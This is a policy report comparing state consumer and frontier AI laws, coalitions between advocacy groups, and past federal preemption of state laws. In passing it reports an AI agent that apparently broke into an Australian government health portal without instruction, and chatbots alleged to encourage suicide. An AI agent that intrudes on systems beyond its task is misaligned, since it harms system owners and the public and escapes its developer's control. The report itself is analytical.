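Consumer AI laws and frontier AI laws such as SB 53 bind many of the same companies. *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's Office, lists the recipients of a 2025 letter about chatbots and children, in which Bonta and 44 other attorneys general told the companies that they had a legal obligation to children as consumers. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as Chai AI and Nomi AI, which sell companion chatbots and probably don't train models near SB 53's computing threshold.

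According to the Associated Press, the states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. If the allegations are true, these conversations have done more physical harm than all three hacking incidents, yet SB 53 would usually not cover them. A chatbot that encourages a suicide in an ordinary conversation has not obviously escaped its developer's control. The act's 50-person threshold also applies to a single incident, so 51 separate suicides would not meet it.

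### Can accumulated harms amount to a catastrophe?

Some writers think it is a mistake to focus on single incidents, even for people who care only about catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that AI could cause a collapse in two ways. One is a sudden, decisive event, such as losing control of a very capable system. The other is a slow accumulation of smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and lost trust, which interact and weaken society until a shock it would once have survived does irreversible damage. On this view, a law against manipulative chatbots helps prevent catastrophe.

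Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a different slow route to harm. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces human labor and judgment, that need shrinks, and people could lose influence over the institutions that govern them without any AI system attacking anyone.

The usual objection is that the last step is speculative. Societies have long lived with fraud, pollution and road deaths, and have usually responded with courts, insurance and regulation before the harms added up to collapse. Kasirzadeh can answer that AI harms may spread through many institutions at once and weaken the courts and news media that would normally correct them. This is possible, but nobody has measured it. A second objection is that if every AI harm contributes to catastrophe, the label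 no longer helps a legislature set priorities.

Consumer statutes also mostly address whether a company treated one person fairly, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that could treat everyone fairly. A bank that replaced all its loan officers with accurate, unbiased software could comply fully with a discrimination law and still move toward the outcome they fear. Colorado's right to have a person reconsider a decision works slightly against that outcome, but it applies only where reconsideration is commercially reasonable. The possibility that harms accumulate is a good reason to take present harms seriously, but it gives little reason to expect today's consumer AI laws to prevent a catastrophe.

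The argument is stronger when applied to the incidents. Breaches that are each too small for SB 53 can together be good evidence that a developer does not control its models. SB 53 applies to breaches one at a time, but a court applying the Unfair Competition Law examines a company's practices, so Bonta could put the 80 incidents into one complaint.

### Definition and jurisdiction

SB 53 fails to cover the Hugging Face attack mainly because of its definitions. California already has authority over the company and an office to receive the report, so the legislature could fix the gap by changing a few lines. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and of events that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures. New York's legislature voted for similar requirements in 2025, but the governor's amendments removed them. Chen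 (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that OpenAI now wants SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards." Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, lists sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs to secure.

A broader definition would bring in many more reports, perhaps more than Cal OES could read. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and rapid notice only for the most severe.

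The gaps in discrimination and chatbot laws also result from their definitions, but there is little reason to close them. To make Colorado's act cover a break-in by an unreleased model, legislators would have to remove its requirement of a decision about a person and add duties for developers' internal testing, which would turn the act into a frontier law.

Jurisdiction is the larger problem in the Medicare case. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who thinks governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. Those laws usually apply only if a person intended to break in, and no one appears to have told the agent to do so. Australia would also need evidence held by a company in California. Its government plans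 AI safety legislation for 2027. That legislation could require developers to notify the government directly, but it would be hard to enforce against a company that refused to comply.

State law can do less about this than about the definitions. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to Cal OES by August 27, two weeks before it emailed the Australian government. But the act does not list foreign governments among those with whom California may share such a report.

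## Do civil-rights and AI safety advocates help or obstruct each other in the states?

Civil-rights groups, unions and consumer advocates usually work on consumer AI laws, while AI safety groups, which worry mainly about catastrophe, work on frontier laws. People from these movements have argued publicly since at least 2023 about which harms deserve attention, but in state legislatures they have mostly left each other's bills alone and sometimes helped.

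### Present harm and future catastrophe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms companies were already causing. They cited worker exploitation, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

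Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released the best-known statement of the other view. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's lobbying arm later sponsored SB 1047, the California frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The state Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the statement in its analysis of the bill.

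The signers did not ask anyone to care less about discrimination, but critics objected because they expected the warning to have that effect. If attention is scarce, a legislator who has voted on a bill about rogue machines may feel that he has dealt with AI. Critics also suspect that companies like hearing that their products could end the world, and that a debate about future machines lets companies avoid answering for the software they sell today.

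Safety advocates can reply that California passed many AI bills in both 2024 and 2025, so attention is not that scarce, and that it is too late to prevent a catastrophe once it has become a present harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, which is surprising if worry about catastrophe benefits them. Some people in the industry are concerned about both kinds of risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier companies listed both entrenched inequality and loss of control of AI systems as risks.

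Industry lobbyists have also used the distraction argument. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate committee that SB 1047 forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats." An advocate who dismisses catastrophic risk at a hearing may therefore be helping a lobby that will oppose her own bill next. By late 2025, consumer advocates were making the same point to Congress. Branch (2025), who works on technology at the consumer group Public Citizen, argued against preemption of state AI laws by telling a House committee that AI's harms were "no longer speculative," citing deepfakes, automated discrimination and fraud.

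### Who took sides on six bills

California has the best records because its committee analyses list the organizations that registered a position. The Assembly committee's list for SB 1047 dates from June 2024. In September 2025, the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) compiled one for SB 53, the frontier law that Newsom signed.

| Bill | Civil-rights, labor, consumer and privacy groups | AI safety groups | Business |
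|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2 for; 2 more for it if amended | For: Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Redwood Research and others | 19 groups against; 2 more against unless amended |
| California SB 53 | At least 8 for | For: Encode, Secure AI Project, Future of Life Institute, Midas Project and others | 8 groups against |
| New York RAISE Act | Unclear | Unclear | US Chamber of Commerce apparently against |
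| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI for |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Colorado AFL-CIO against | Unclear | Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce against |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Unclear | Unclear | State business lobby sought to narrow it |

The evidence for New York and Illinois is thin, because their bill documents do not sort supporters from opponents as California's analyses do.

The two groups behind SB 1047 were SEIU California, a union of service workers, and the Latino Community Foundation, out of 39 supporters in all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and Oakland Privacy would have supported it with changes. Fifteen months later at least eight of SB 53's 48 supporters came from this side:

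- the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and a district council of the Iron Workers,
- Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute, which work on behalf of children,
- Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and Tech Oversight California, which try to restrain technology companies.

Sorting the groups takes some judgment. The comparison probably overstates the growth because the June 2024 list leaves out supporters who joined in the last two months of the SB 1047 campaign. It also omits the Iron Workers council, which had backed the bill at its April hearing.

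Few civil-rights organizations in the narrow sense appear on the lists of registered supporters and opponents of California's two frontier bills. The ACLU and the NAACP are on neither list, and the Latino Community Foundation is missing from the one for SB 53. Their absence does not imply opposition, since an organization with few lobbyists has to choose its bills. No union, civil-rights or consumer group registered against either bill. The alliance in California is mainly between safety groups, unions, and groups that work on children, privacy and the power of technology companies.

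Part of the reason is that the frontier bills served these allies' interests. Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both bills, praised SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster as a way to reduce the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Unions had reason to like the bill's whistleblower protections, and the three labor bodies stayed on the list even after late amendments removed contractors from those protections.

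Some supporters of consumer AI bills have also backed safety bills. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 2930, a 2024 bill on automated decisions that would have required impact assessments, chaired the Assembly committee that heard SB 1047. The committee's amendments made outside audits mandatory from 2028 and removed an exemption for developers who certified their own models as safe. Its analysis called the bill's requirements "the bare minimum." In 2026 the California Federation of Labor Unions, which had backed SB 53, sponsored SB 947, a bill on automated decisions at work, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2026).

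The clearest case of an advocacy group opposing one of these bills is the Colorado AFL-CIO's opposition to SB 24-205, the state's 2024 AI discrimination act. Safety groups had no known part in it. Kjersten Forseth of the union federation opposed the bill at its House hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly, and Modugno (2024) testified against it for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Forseth later supported a bill to re-enact the act's standards, as did witnesses from AARP, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Colorado Center on Law and Policy. The federation was therefore probably objecting to how legislators had written the first version, rather than to regulating AI.

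In 2026, nobody testified against the milder replacement bill at its first hearing, though labor advocates and technology associations both asked for amendments (The Sum & Substance, *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee*, 2026). Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who helped negotiate the bill, said that "tradeoffs and concessions were made on all sides," according to News From The States.

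Connecticut's SB 5 combined a whistleblower section for frontier developers with rules on hiring software, so safety advocates and unions both needed it to pass. PPC Land reports that the hiring rules came from the legislature's labor committee. CBIA, the state's main business lobby, worked throughout the session to narrow the bill, according to its *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026).

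### Allies against preemption

The alliance is most visible in Washington, where groups from both movements opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that House Republicans proposed in May 2025. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a joint letter to Congress, groups that described their work as civil rights, consumer protection and responsible innovation wrote about hiring, housing, health care, policing and finance. PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations* reports on a letter whose signers included Public Citizen and the Alphabet Workers Union. EFF (2025) also opposed the moratorium, arguing that states had responded to AI's harms much faster than Congress.

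Encode, the youth-led safety group that sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, opposed the moratorium on consumer-protection grounds. Its statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* is about deepfake pornography and scams against older people. The Consumer Federation of America's statement, which appears beside it, is similar. Encode may have chosen these harms because they would persuade senators, but it had also worked on present harms before. Sneha Revanur started the group in 2020 to fight Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms.

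The same pattern repeated that autumn, when Republican leaders tried to put preemption in the defense bill. Common Dreams (2025) reported that Branch asked for national protections "as a regulatory floor." Matsui (2025), a California Democrat in the House, defended Utah's chatbot rules, New York City's hiring-software law and SB 53 in a single letter.

Representative Lori Trahan attacked preemption at a House hearing that November, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, posted the video with praise. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission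 rejected it within hours.

Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the union federation, said that tying states' hands was "not acceptable," according to MeriTalk. Public Citizen also criticized the draft, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Among AI safety advocates, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. That month, 203 state lawmakers, who came from neither movement, also opposed a three-year freeze.

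The June draft is a fair but imperfect test of whether consumer advocates will defend frontier laws. It left alone state rules on the use of AI and targeted the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A union that cared only about hiring software could have stayed quiet, but Shuler objected to preemption of state power over both "the development and implementation of AI." Consumer advocates also had something of their own to lose, however. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. Some may also have feared that judges would read "development" broadly.

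Safety advocates in turn helped civil-rights advocates. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it, partly because state laws already did far more than it did for child safety and consumer protection.

### Where their interests differ

Consumer and civil-rights advocates often want people to be able to sue, because an attorney general will never get to most individual cases. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, one group objected that the moratorium would block suits by people whom AI systems had injured, defrauded or discriminated against. Safety groups have less use for such suits, because the victims of a catastrophe can sue only after it has happened, whereas a rejected job applicant can sue in time to change how an employer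 hires next year. The sponsors of SB 53 gave up little by accepting a law under which whistleblowers are the only private parties who can sue, but a civil-rights group that made the same concession in a hiring bill would lose much of what it wanted.

Safety advocates promote their bills by promising to exempt almost everyone. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, said that companies building applications on top of AI models would have "zero new duties" under SB 1047. Encode made a similar promise about startups. But a discrimination law needs to reach the small software vendors that Wiener exempted, because they may sell the tools that screen job applicants. When safety advocates cite light burdens on small firms as a sign of a sensible AI law, they make Colorado's 2024 act look worse.

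Business lobbyists can exploit this difference by opposing both kinds of bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. Colorado's act did regulate high-risk applications, and the Denver chamber opposed it too.

Civil-rights and AI safety enforcement could compete for money inside one office. According to the Senate Rules Committee's analysis, California's Justice Department expected enforcement of SB 53 to cost about $2 million a year, including eight positions in its Consumer Protection Section, and told legislators that it could not absorb the cost. Without new money, the section would have to neglect one kind of case, so both movements would gain by asking for funding together.

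Unions and consumer groups win most of their AI laws in state capitals, so they would lose a great deal if Congress stopped states from passing them. Safety advocates may see state law as a temporary substitute for national rules, because a dangerous model endangers people in every state, wherever its developer is based. They can reasonably accept weaker state powers in return for strong federal audits. SB 53's sponsors accepted a small trade of this kind when they kept supporting the bill after late amendments barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

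### Safety groups divide over the FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte rewrote their draft in seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and stronger rules on audits and reporting. Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from what it calls a broad coalition. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the bill was "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it the strongest federal frontier bill so far, and Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft.

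The collection includes no quotations from unions or from the consumer and civil-rights groups that had opposed the June draft. Because a sponsor's office chose the quotations, these groups' absence is only weak evidence that they disliked the bill. It suggests that the sponsors had been working mainly to win over safety groups and specialists in auditing AI.

ARI's reaction was cooler. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credits the sponsors with fixing some problems but raises several objections:

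- Preemption would begin at once, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop.
- Loose drafting could extend preemption from catastrophic risk to laws that protect patients and consumers.
- Preemption would never expire, although the June draft had limited it to three years.
- Employees would have no channel for reporting violations.

The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Calvin also said important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, shared ARI's worry that states would lose their laws before federal replacements were ready. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organizations, wanted the government to be able to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe was imminent. These groups might all support an amended bill.

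They still differed over how much to risk for a federal law. Bullock thought that passing any bill of this kind would be a "heavy lift," which would be a reason to back the best one available. ARI focused on the years when developers might face neither state law nor working federal audits. It also raised the possible damage to consumer laws, which the others quoted in Trahan's collection did not.

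The rewrite probably helped consumer advocates more than defenders of SB 53. The sponsors narrowed preemption from state laws on AI development in general to laws on the subjects that frontier laws cover. The joint campaign against the June draft therefore made the bill safer for consumer laws but left frontier laws open to preemption.

### What holds the alliance together

The threat of federal preemption better explains why this alliance grew than why it formed. The Iron Workers council backed SB 1047 in April 2024 and SEIU California had done so by June, about a year before House Republicans proposed the moratorium. Most of the other labor, children's and technology groups on SB 53's list of supporters appeared after the moratorium fight. The common threat may have brought them in, but SB 53 was also easier to support because it was milder than SB 1047 and followed the advice of the governor's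 own experts.

Supporters of preemption have helped the two groups work together by attacking all kinds of state AI laws at once. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative group that campaigns against regulation, asked Congress for temporary preemption and described state AI rules in general as often broad, vague and inconsistent. A union and a safety group can each assume that this complaint is about the law it supports.

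A federal bill would strain the alliance most if it set strong safety rules, permanently preempted state frontier laws and reliably protected consumer laws. Encode and similar groups would gain a lot from it, and unions would lose little themselves. If unions opposed it on principle, some safety advocates would come to see them as the obstacle. If unions let it pass, ARI would be defending SB 53 with far fewer allies. The FRONTIER Act came close to being such a bill, and the first split it caused was among safety groups. Trahan's November outline would avoid the choice by setting a federal minimum that states could exceed, which would give safety advocates a national rule without reducing unions' power in the states.

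Nobody has yet tested safety groups with the opposite offer, in which Congress would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act alone but override state laws on hiring and lending software. Encode defended consumer laws in 2025, but the moratorium also threatened Encode's own bills. The closest current test is the xAI lawsuit, which involves only Colorado's consumer law. A safety group's brief supporting Colorado would be better evidence of loyalty than any joint letter against preemption, because the group would have nothing of its own at stake.

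## How did state consumer laws shape federal law in other fields?

Earlier conflicts give some idea of what Congress might offer unions and safety groups, though this is still a guess. States also acted first on junk email, toxic chemicals, predatory mortgages and data privacy, and in each field companies then asked for one national rule.

The law professor Roderick Hills thinks this process is healthy. In a passage that Adkins and colleagues quote, he argues that state regulation makes Congress "a more honest and democratically accountable regulator." Companies that face strict state laws have to ask Congress for relief, and Congress then has to deal openly with a subject it might have ignored. What happened in the four fields supports his view only in part.

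### Email: a weak federal law within three months

By the end of 2003, 36 states regulated commercial email. In *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act*, Ford (2005) counted 32 states that banned at least one kind of false information, 21 that made senders stop emailing recipients who asked them to, and 22 that required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line so people could filter out advertisements. Marketers had learned to follow one set of practices that satisfied nearly all of these laws, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1* (2003).

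In September 2003, California enacted SB 186, which banned commercial email to anyone who had not agreed to receive it. Delaware already had a consent rule, but California was too large a market to ignore, and senders usually cannot tell from an email address which state the recipient lives in. Consumers Union's *California Governor Davis Signs Anti-Spam Bill* (2003) called the law a model for the country and warned that Congress might block it.

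The Direct Marketing Association had already backed a preemptive federal bill in 2002, according to InternetNews' *Spam Law Foe Reverses Direction*, but California's SB 186 made the demand for preemption urgent. In October 2003 the association announced that it was working on a federal law to "preempt state law, including SB 186," as beSpacific reported in *Marketing Association Seeks To Preempt CA Privacy Law*. In November it joined two other advertising groups in an open letter to Congress, warning that California's law would make ad-supported newsletters illegal. Parker (2003), in *Ad Groups Urge Congress To Pass Anti-Spam Law*, quotes their argument that "e-mail cannot be tailored to avoid state boundaries."

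Congress agreed within weeks, and the House passed the bill 392 to 5. eWeek's *Anti-Spam Legislation Advances* reports that John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, regretted overriding stricter state laws. Zoe Lofgren of California said she could not vote for the bill for that reason, according to ClickZ's *Lawmakers*. President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, and it took effect on January 1, 2004, the day California's consent rule would have begun. Congress included a version of the patchwork argument in its findings, writing in U.S. Code's *15 USC 7701* that state laws "impose different standards and requirements."

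According to Ford, the act overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit "falsity or deception." It overrode California's consent rule, along with labeling rules in 22 states that marketers had tolerated for years. This is good evidence for the concern that a strict consumer law in one state can provoke Congress into removing milder laws in others.

The federal act left state bans on deceptive email in place. Ford argued that states could also keep their own ways of enforcing those bans, including suits by recipients, who cannot sue under the federal act. Californians still bring such suits.

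On paper, the federal act was weaker than California's law. It let a company email anyone until that person objected or, as a critic quoted by LinuxSecurity put it, gave each marketer "one free shot at each consumer's e-mail inbox." It is less clear how much more spam people received as a result. In *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), the FTC judged the act effective because most legitimate marketers were following its rules and because officials and internet providers had brought more than 50 cases. But it credited better filters for the drop in spam reaching inboxes. The FTC also said it had brought 62 spam cases before the act and 21 since, so it had not needed a special email law to sue spammers.

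The best independent test of the CAN-SPAM Act found little effect. Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, collected 2,071,965 spam messages sent to bait addresses between 1998 and 2008 and compared the monthly trend before and after the act. He found no observable change in the volume of spam or in how much of it came from the United States. Compliance with two of the three requirements he tested did not change, and compliance with the third fell. His later study of 5.5 million messages up to 2013, published on LSE's blog (LSE, 2015), also found no obvious change when the act began, but it did find signs that prosecutions and fines deterred spammers.

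Many spammers forged their addresses and sent messages through other people's computers, and they would have ignored California's law too. Californians mainly lost the power to refuse in advance any advertising from businesses that obey the law.

### Chemicals: a stronger law in exchange for part of the states' power

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate unreasonable risks from chemicals but made this very difficult. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos. States adopted their own rules. California had required warnings about hazardous chemicals since voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. Washington and Maine restricted flame retardants in household goods, and in 2009 Minnesota banned BPA, an ingredient in hard plastics, from baby bottles.

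The American Chemistry Council, the manufacturers' main trade group, called for updating the 1976 act in 2009 and later supported a bipartisan Senate bill. Companies wanted a federal program credible enough to reassure customers, along with limits on new state rules. The two sides then bargained over those limits. According to a Congressional Research Service comparison of the 2015 bills, one would have stopped states from adding restrictions on a chemical while EPA assessed it, possibly for several years. A rival bill would have removed the existing preemption clause.

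President Obama signed the Lautenberg Act on June 22, 2016. It gave EPA money from industry fees and enforceable deadlines for reviewing chemicals. In return, states generally cannot add restrictions on a chemical once EPA has found that it poses no unreasonable risk or has regulated it. Congress also kept a version of the pause on new state restrictions while EPA assesses a chemical.

The preemption has several limits. It covers only the uses and risks that EPA considered (U.S. Code, 2018), and states can still make companies report information that federal law does not already require. EPA's *Highlights of Key Provisions* explains that states keep the restrictions they adopted before April 22, 2016. They can also keep adding requirements under state laws that were in effect on August 31, 2003, which protects Proposition 65. States can also apply for waivers, as *Title I of the Toxic Substances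 Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) explains.

People in states without chemical programs gained protection, and people in the strictest states kept nearly all of theirs, but states lost some power to go further. *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026), from the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future, concludes that the act infringed unduly on state authority but that states can still lead on "many, if not most, chemicals."

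There is less evidence about health. EPA did not ban the last form of asbestos still used in the United States until 2024. Its slowness also left states free to act, because its decisions trigger most federal preemption of state chemical laws. Since 2016, Maine and Minnesota have passed broad restrictions on PFAS, a family of very long-lasting chemicals. CAN-SPAM, by contrast, preempted state spam laws as soon as it took effect, regardless of what federal officials did afterwards.

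### Mortgages: a regulator acted without Congress

North Carolina passed the first broad state law against predatory lending in 1999, and by early 2004 more than 30 states had followed. These laws restricted practices such as high fees and heavy penalties for paying off a loan early.

Lenders asked both Congress and regulators for relief from state lending laws. A House bill to replace those laws with national rules did not pass. National City, a large bank, succeeded with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks. In 2003 the OCC told it that federal law overrode Georgia's lending law for national banks. In January 2004 the agency extended this reasoning to every state. The OCC's *Bank activities and operations and real estate lending and appraisals* let national banks ignore state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their lending,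 deposit-taking or other powers. The rule grew out of a dispute over predatory mortgages, but it also covered state laws on bank accounts.

The OCC argued that the growing patchwork of state laws imposed heavy costs, especially on smaller banks operating in several states. It also offered a substitute for those laws. Comptroller John Hawke told the Senate that the OCC's rule barred national banks everywhere from making consumer loans based mainly on what they could recover by foreclosing, rather than on whether the borrower could repay (Hawke 2004).

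State bank regulators, consumer groups and even mortgage bankers objected to the OCC's preemption rule, according to the Congressional Research Service, which noted that no federal statute explicitly gave the OCC power to issue such rules. The mortgage bankers probably objected because companies without a national charter still had to follow state law while competing with banks that did not. Congress did not act on a bill to overturn the rule.

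Protection for the affected borrowers weakened. The UNC Center for Community Capital's *The Preemption Effect* (2010) describes the federal standards as substantially less restrictive than many of the state laws and links the rule to riskier lending by national banks. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending* reports that in June 2008 the foreclosure rate was 12% higher in states without strong predatory-lending laws than in states with them (for example, 56 foreclosures per 1,000 loans rather than 50).

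States with strong lending laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect foreclosures, so comparing lenders within the same housing markets gives better evidence. After the 2004 rule, national banks in states with predatory-lending laws increased their loans with early-payment penalties and other complex terms more than lenders still under state law did. The rule did not cause the crisis by itself, since many risky loans came from lenders it did not cover.

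Congress strengthened federal consumer protection only after six years and a financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 narrowed the OCC's power to preempt state consumer laws, created a federal consumer-finance agency and required mortgage lenders nationwide to check that borrowers could repay.

### Privacy: two bills that failed

California passed the country's first comprehensive consumer-privacy law in 2018, and its voters strengthened it in 2020. Four other states had passed their own by mid-2022. Illinois has let people sue over the misuse of fingerprints and face scans since 2008.

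Technology companies wanted one national standard and few private lawsuits. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have given them part of this. It would have overridden state laws that its provisions covered, with exceptions that included the Illinois law, but it would have allowed some private suits. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank that favored preemption, complained about the "long list of excluded laws and topics" in *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Review, Part 1* (2022). A House committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022).

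Californians tried to change the bill. Representative Anna Eshoo proposed making it a floor that states could exceed, but the committee did not adopt her amendment, according to IAPP's *Is that a mirage or a real-life bipartisan privacy compromise?* The revised bill let California's privacy agency enforce the new federal law, though ten state attorneys general still objected to the preemption, according to BCLP's *Recently amended pending federal privacy legislation continues to receive support and criticism*. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House and a representative from San Francisco, made the decisive objection. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022) described her opposition as potentially fatal to the bill. The House never voted on it. Preemption was not the only obstacle, since Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired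 the Senate committee that would have handled the bill, also thought its enforcement too weak.

On April 7, 2024, Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers released a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act. California's privacy agency warned that broad preemption "could freeze protections for the next thirty years," according to IAPP's *CPPA outlines concerns with proposed APRA* (2024). But the bill collapsed over its civil-rights provision. Some Republicans objected to the provision, McMorris Rodgers dropped it, and Democrats and civil-society groups then withdrew their support, according to Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*. The bill never got a vote in the full committee.

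Californians kept their privacy law. About twenty states now have comprehensive privacy laws, most of them weaker than California's, and people in other states have no comprehensive law. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* blamed Californians' pride in their law for blocking a strong federal bill. The criticism has some force. Two years before Colorado passed its AI discrimination act, the 2022 federal bill would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to assess their algorithms nationwide. Because neither federal bill became law, nobody can measure whether the national gain would have outweighed California's loss.

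### What separated the cases, and what is true of AI

| Condition | Email | Chemicals | Mortgages | Privacy | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did companies ask for the same thing? | Yes | Mostly | No, banks and mortgage companies split | Mostly | Agree on a national rule, but not on its content |
| Did a state rule effectively bind companies nationwide? | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Not yet |
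| Could a federal agency take over? | Partly | Yes, with new powers and fees | Yes, for national banks | Partly | No |
| Where did advocates stand? | Mostly against | Divided | Against | Divided, then mostly against | United on broad preemption, divided on frontier laws |
| Protection compared with the strictest state | Weaker | Similar at first, with less room to grow | Weaker until 2010 | Unchanged | Undecided |

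Congress acted fastest on email, where companies agreed on what they wanted and faced a deadline. AI companies are less united. Their trade groups want a single national standard, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each backed a state frontier law. Companies that use AI to hire or lend also have different interests from companies that train frontier models. A federal bill that exempted developers, but not deployers, from state law would divide the two groups much as the OCC's rule divided banks and mortgage companies.

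AI companies also face no deadline like the one email marketers had. Colorado's 2024 act came closest to setting one, but it never took effect. Developers can meet several states' disclosure rules at once, so the current frontier laws do not create the kind of problem that California's consent rule did. A ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, would come much closer to doing so, because a developer can hardly release a model in 49 states and keep it out of the fiftieth. If states want to avoid a repeat of 2003, a strict frontier law like this may be a greater risk than another consumer law about notices.

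The chemicals bargain depended on an agency that could carry it out. No federal agency can now require a frontier developer to do what SB 53 requires, and the White House has proposed no new regulator. Hung (2026) points out in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the 2025 moratorium would have frozen state laws without putting federal oversight in their place. Hung proposes conditional preemption with waivers for states, similar to the chemicals law. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws before federal audits were ready, which is an argument for the same approach.

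The mortgage case also shows the risk that a federal agency will override state laws. The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI, like the OCC's rule, relies on an old federal statute to displace new state laws. But the OCC issued a binding rule for banks that it chartered and inspected, and the Supreme Court sided with it in 2007 on a related question about banks' subsidiaries. The FTC does not license AI developers and has proposed only a statement of policy. Courts have also deferred less to agencies' readings of statutes since a 2024 Supreme Court decision. State AI laws are therefore probably safer from the FTC than state lending laws were from the OCC.

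Opposition from advocates mattered most when someone with power over the bill shared it. Lofgren's objection in 2003 changed nothing, but Pelosi could keep a bill that had passed committee 53 to 2 from reaching the floor. Marsha Blackburn had similar influence in the 2025 moratorium fight because other Republicans took her vote and arguments seriously. Members of Congress do not necessarily defend their own states' laws, however. For example, Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is from California.

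The 2024 privacy bill is the most relevant case for alliances between civil-rights and safety groups. It lost Democratic support when its sponsors removed a civil-rights provision. An AI bill that weakened discrimination laws and overrode state frontier laws could lose Democrats in the same way. If it needed their votes to pass, both sets of laws would survive. Civil-rights groups would have less reason to object to a bill that overrode only frontier laws.

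### How far four cases can go

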